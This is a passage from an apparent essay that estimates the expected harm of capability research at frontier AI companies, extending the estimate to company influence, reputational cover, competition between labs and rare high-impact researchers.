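Seventeen years shared among eight billion people is about 0.07 seconds each. In the illustration, someone who spends the same fifth of a year on capability research at a frontier company brings AI forward by about five minutes. If AI has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone when it arrives, the expected loss from those five minutes is about 8,000 years of life, roughly 470 times the seventeen years.

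The type of work probably explains much of this gap, since the 17 years came from an estimate for an average AI project. A reader of *A BOTEC estimating the effects of an AI capabilities project* argued that almost all the danger comes from work that advances the frontier, and that the average project might even slow AI down by distracting people. The author found this plausible. If the reader is right, an engineer does less harm with a side project than in a job at a frontier company.

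The calculation also counts only harms, and another reader objected that anything looks bad if you leave out its benefits. The author had left them out on purpose, but later noticed a bigger problem. If nobody can change the odds that AI goes well, bringing it forward could be good for people alive now, because those who survive would enjoy its benefits for longer. Acceleration is therefore clearly bad only if the time it takes away could be used for something, such as improving those odds.

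### What the sum leaves out

The illustration leaves out influence on a company's decisions. If a head of safety made a 16-day pause like OpenAI's one percentage point more likely, the expected gain would be 3.8 hours, nearly as much as the gain from a year of research. The true gain would be smaller, because OpenAI began training a stronger model during its pause. Influence can also be harmful, for instance when a safety-minded executive argues for weakening a commitment.

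It also leaves out reputation. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* argues that a company that looks serious about safety finds it easier to lobby politicians and to recruit idealistic capability researchers. The 101st safety researcher does 2.0 hours of good a year, before subtracting what a replacement would have done. To cancel that, she would have to attract four or five ordinary capability researchers who would otherwise have stayed out of the field. Another little-known safety researcher won't attract that many, but a famous scientist might. When readers asked Christiano how his research could turn out to have been bad for the world, one possibility he gave was that it would provide social cover for irresponsible projects, though he thought he was more likely to crowd out people who would have done better work.

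The sum also leaves out competition, because it treats the number of companies and their budgets as fixed. But OpenAI put more into its programming tool after Anthropic pulled ahead. An employee who helps her company overtake a rival can therefore speed up both companies, even if she does so by improving the model's reliability.

Treating all researchers as equal leaves out the rare people who have very large effects. Christiano estimated his own effect at OpenAI at about 26 hours a year, the same as 60 ordinary capability researchers in the illustration. One of 80,000 Hours' experts imagined a more extreme case, a stroke of genius that brings AGI forward by six months. An ordinary researcher would take 10,000 years to contribute as much. If one capability researcher in 10,000 had such an idea each year, the average harm from a capability job would double.

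The expert advised anyone who has the idea to consider not telling her employer. A colleague who came for the salary would have no reason to keep quiet, so this is one way a safety-motivated person could be the better hire even on a pretraining team. How long her silence delays AGI depends on how soon someone else has the same idea. If a rival would find it a month later, the delay is one month, not six.
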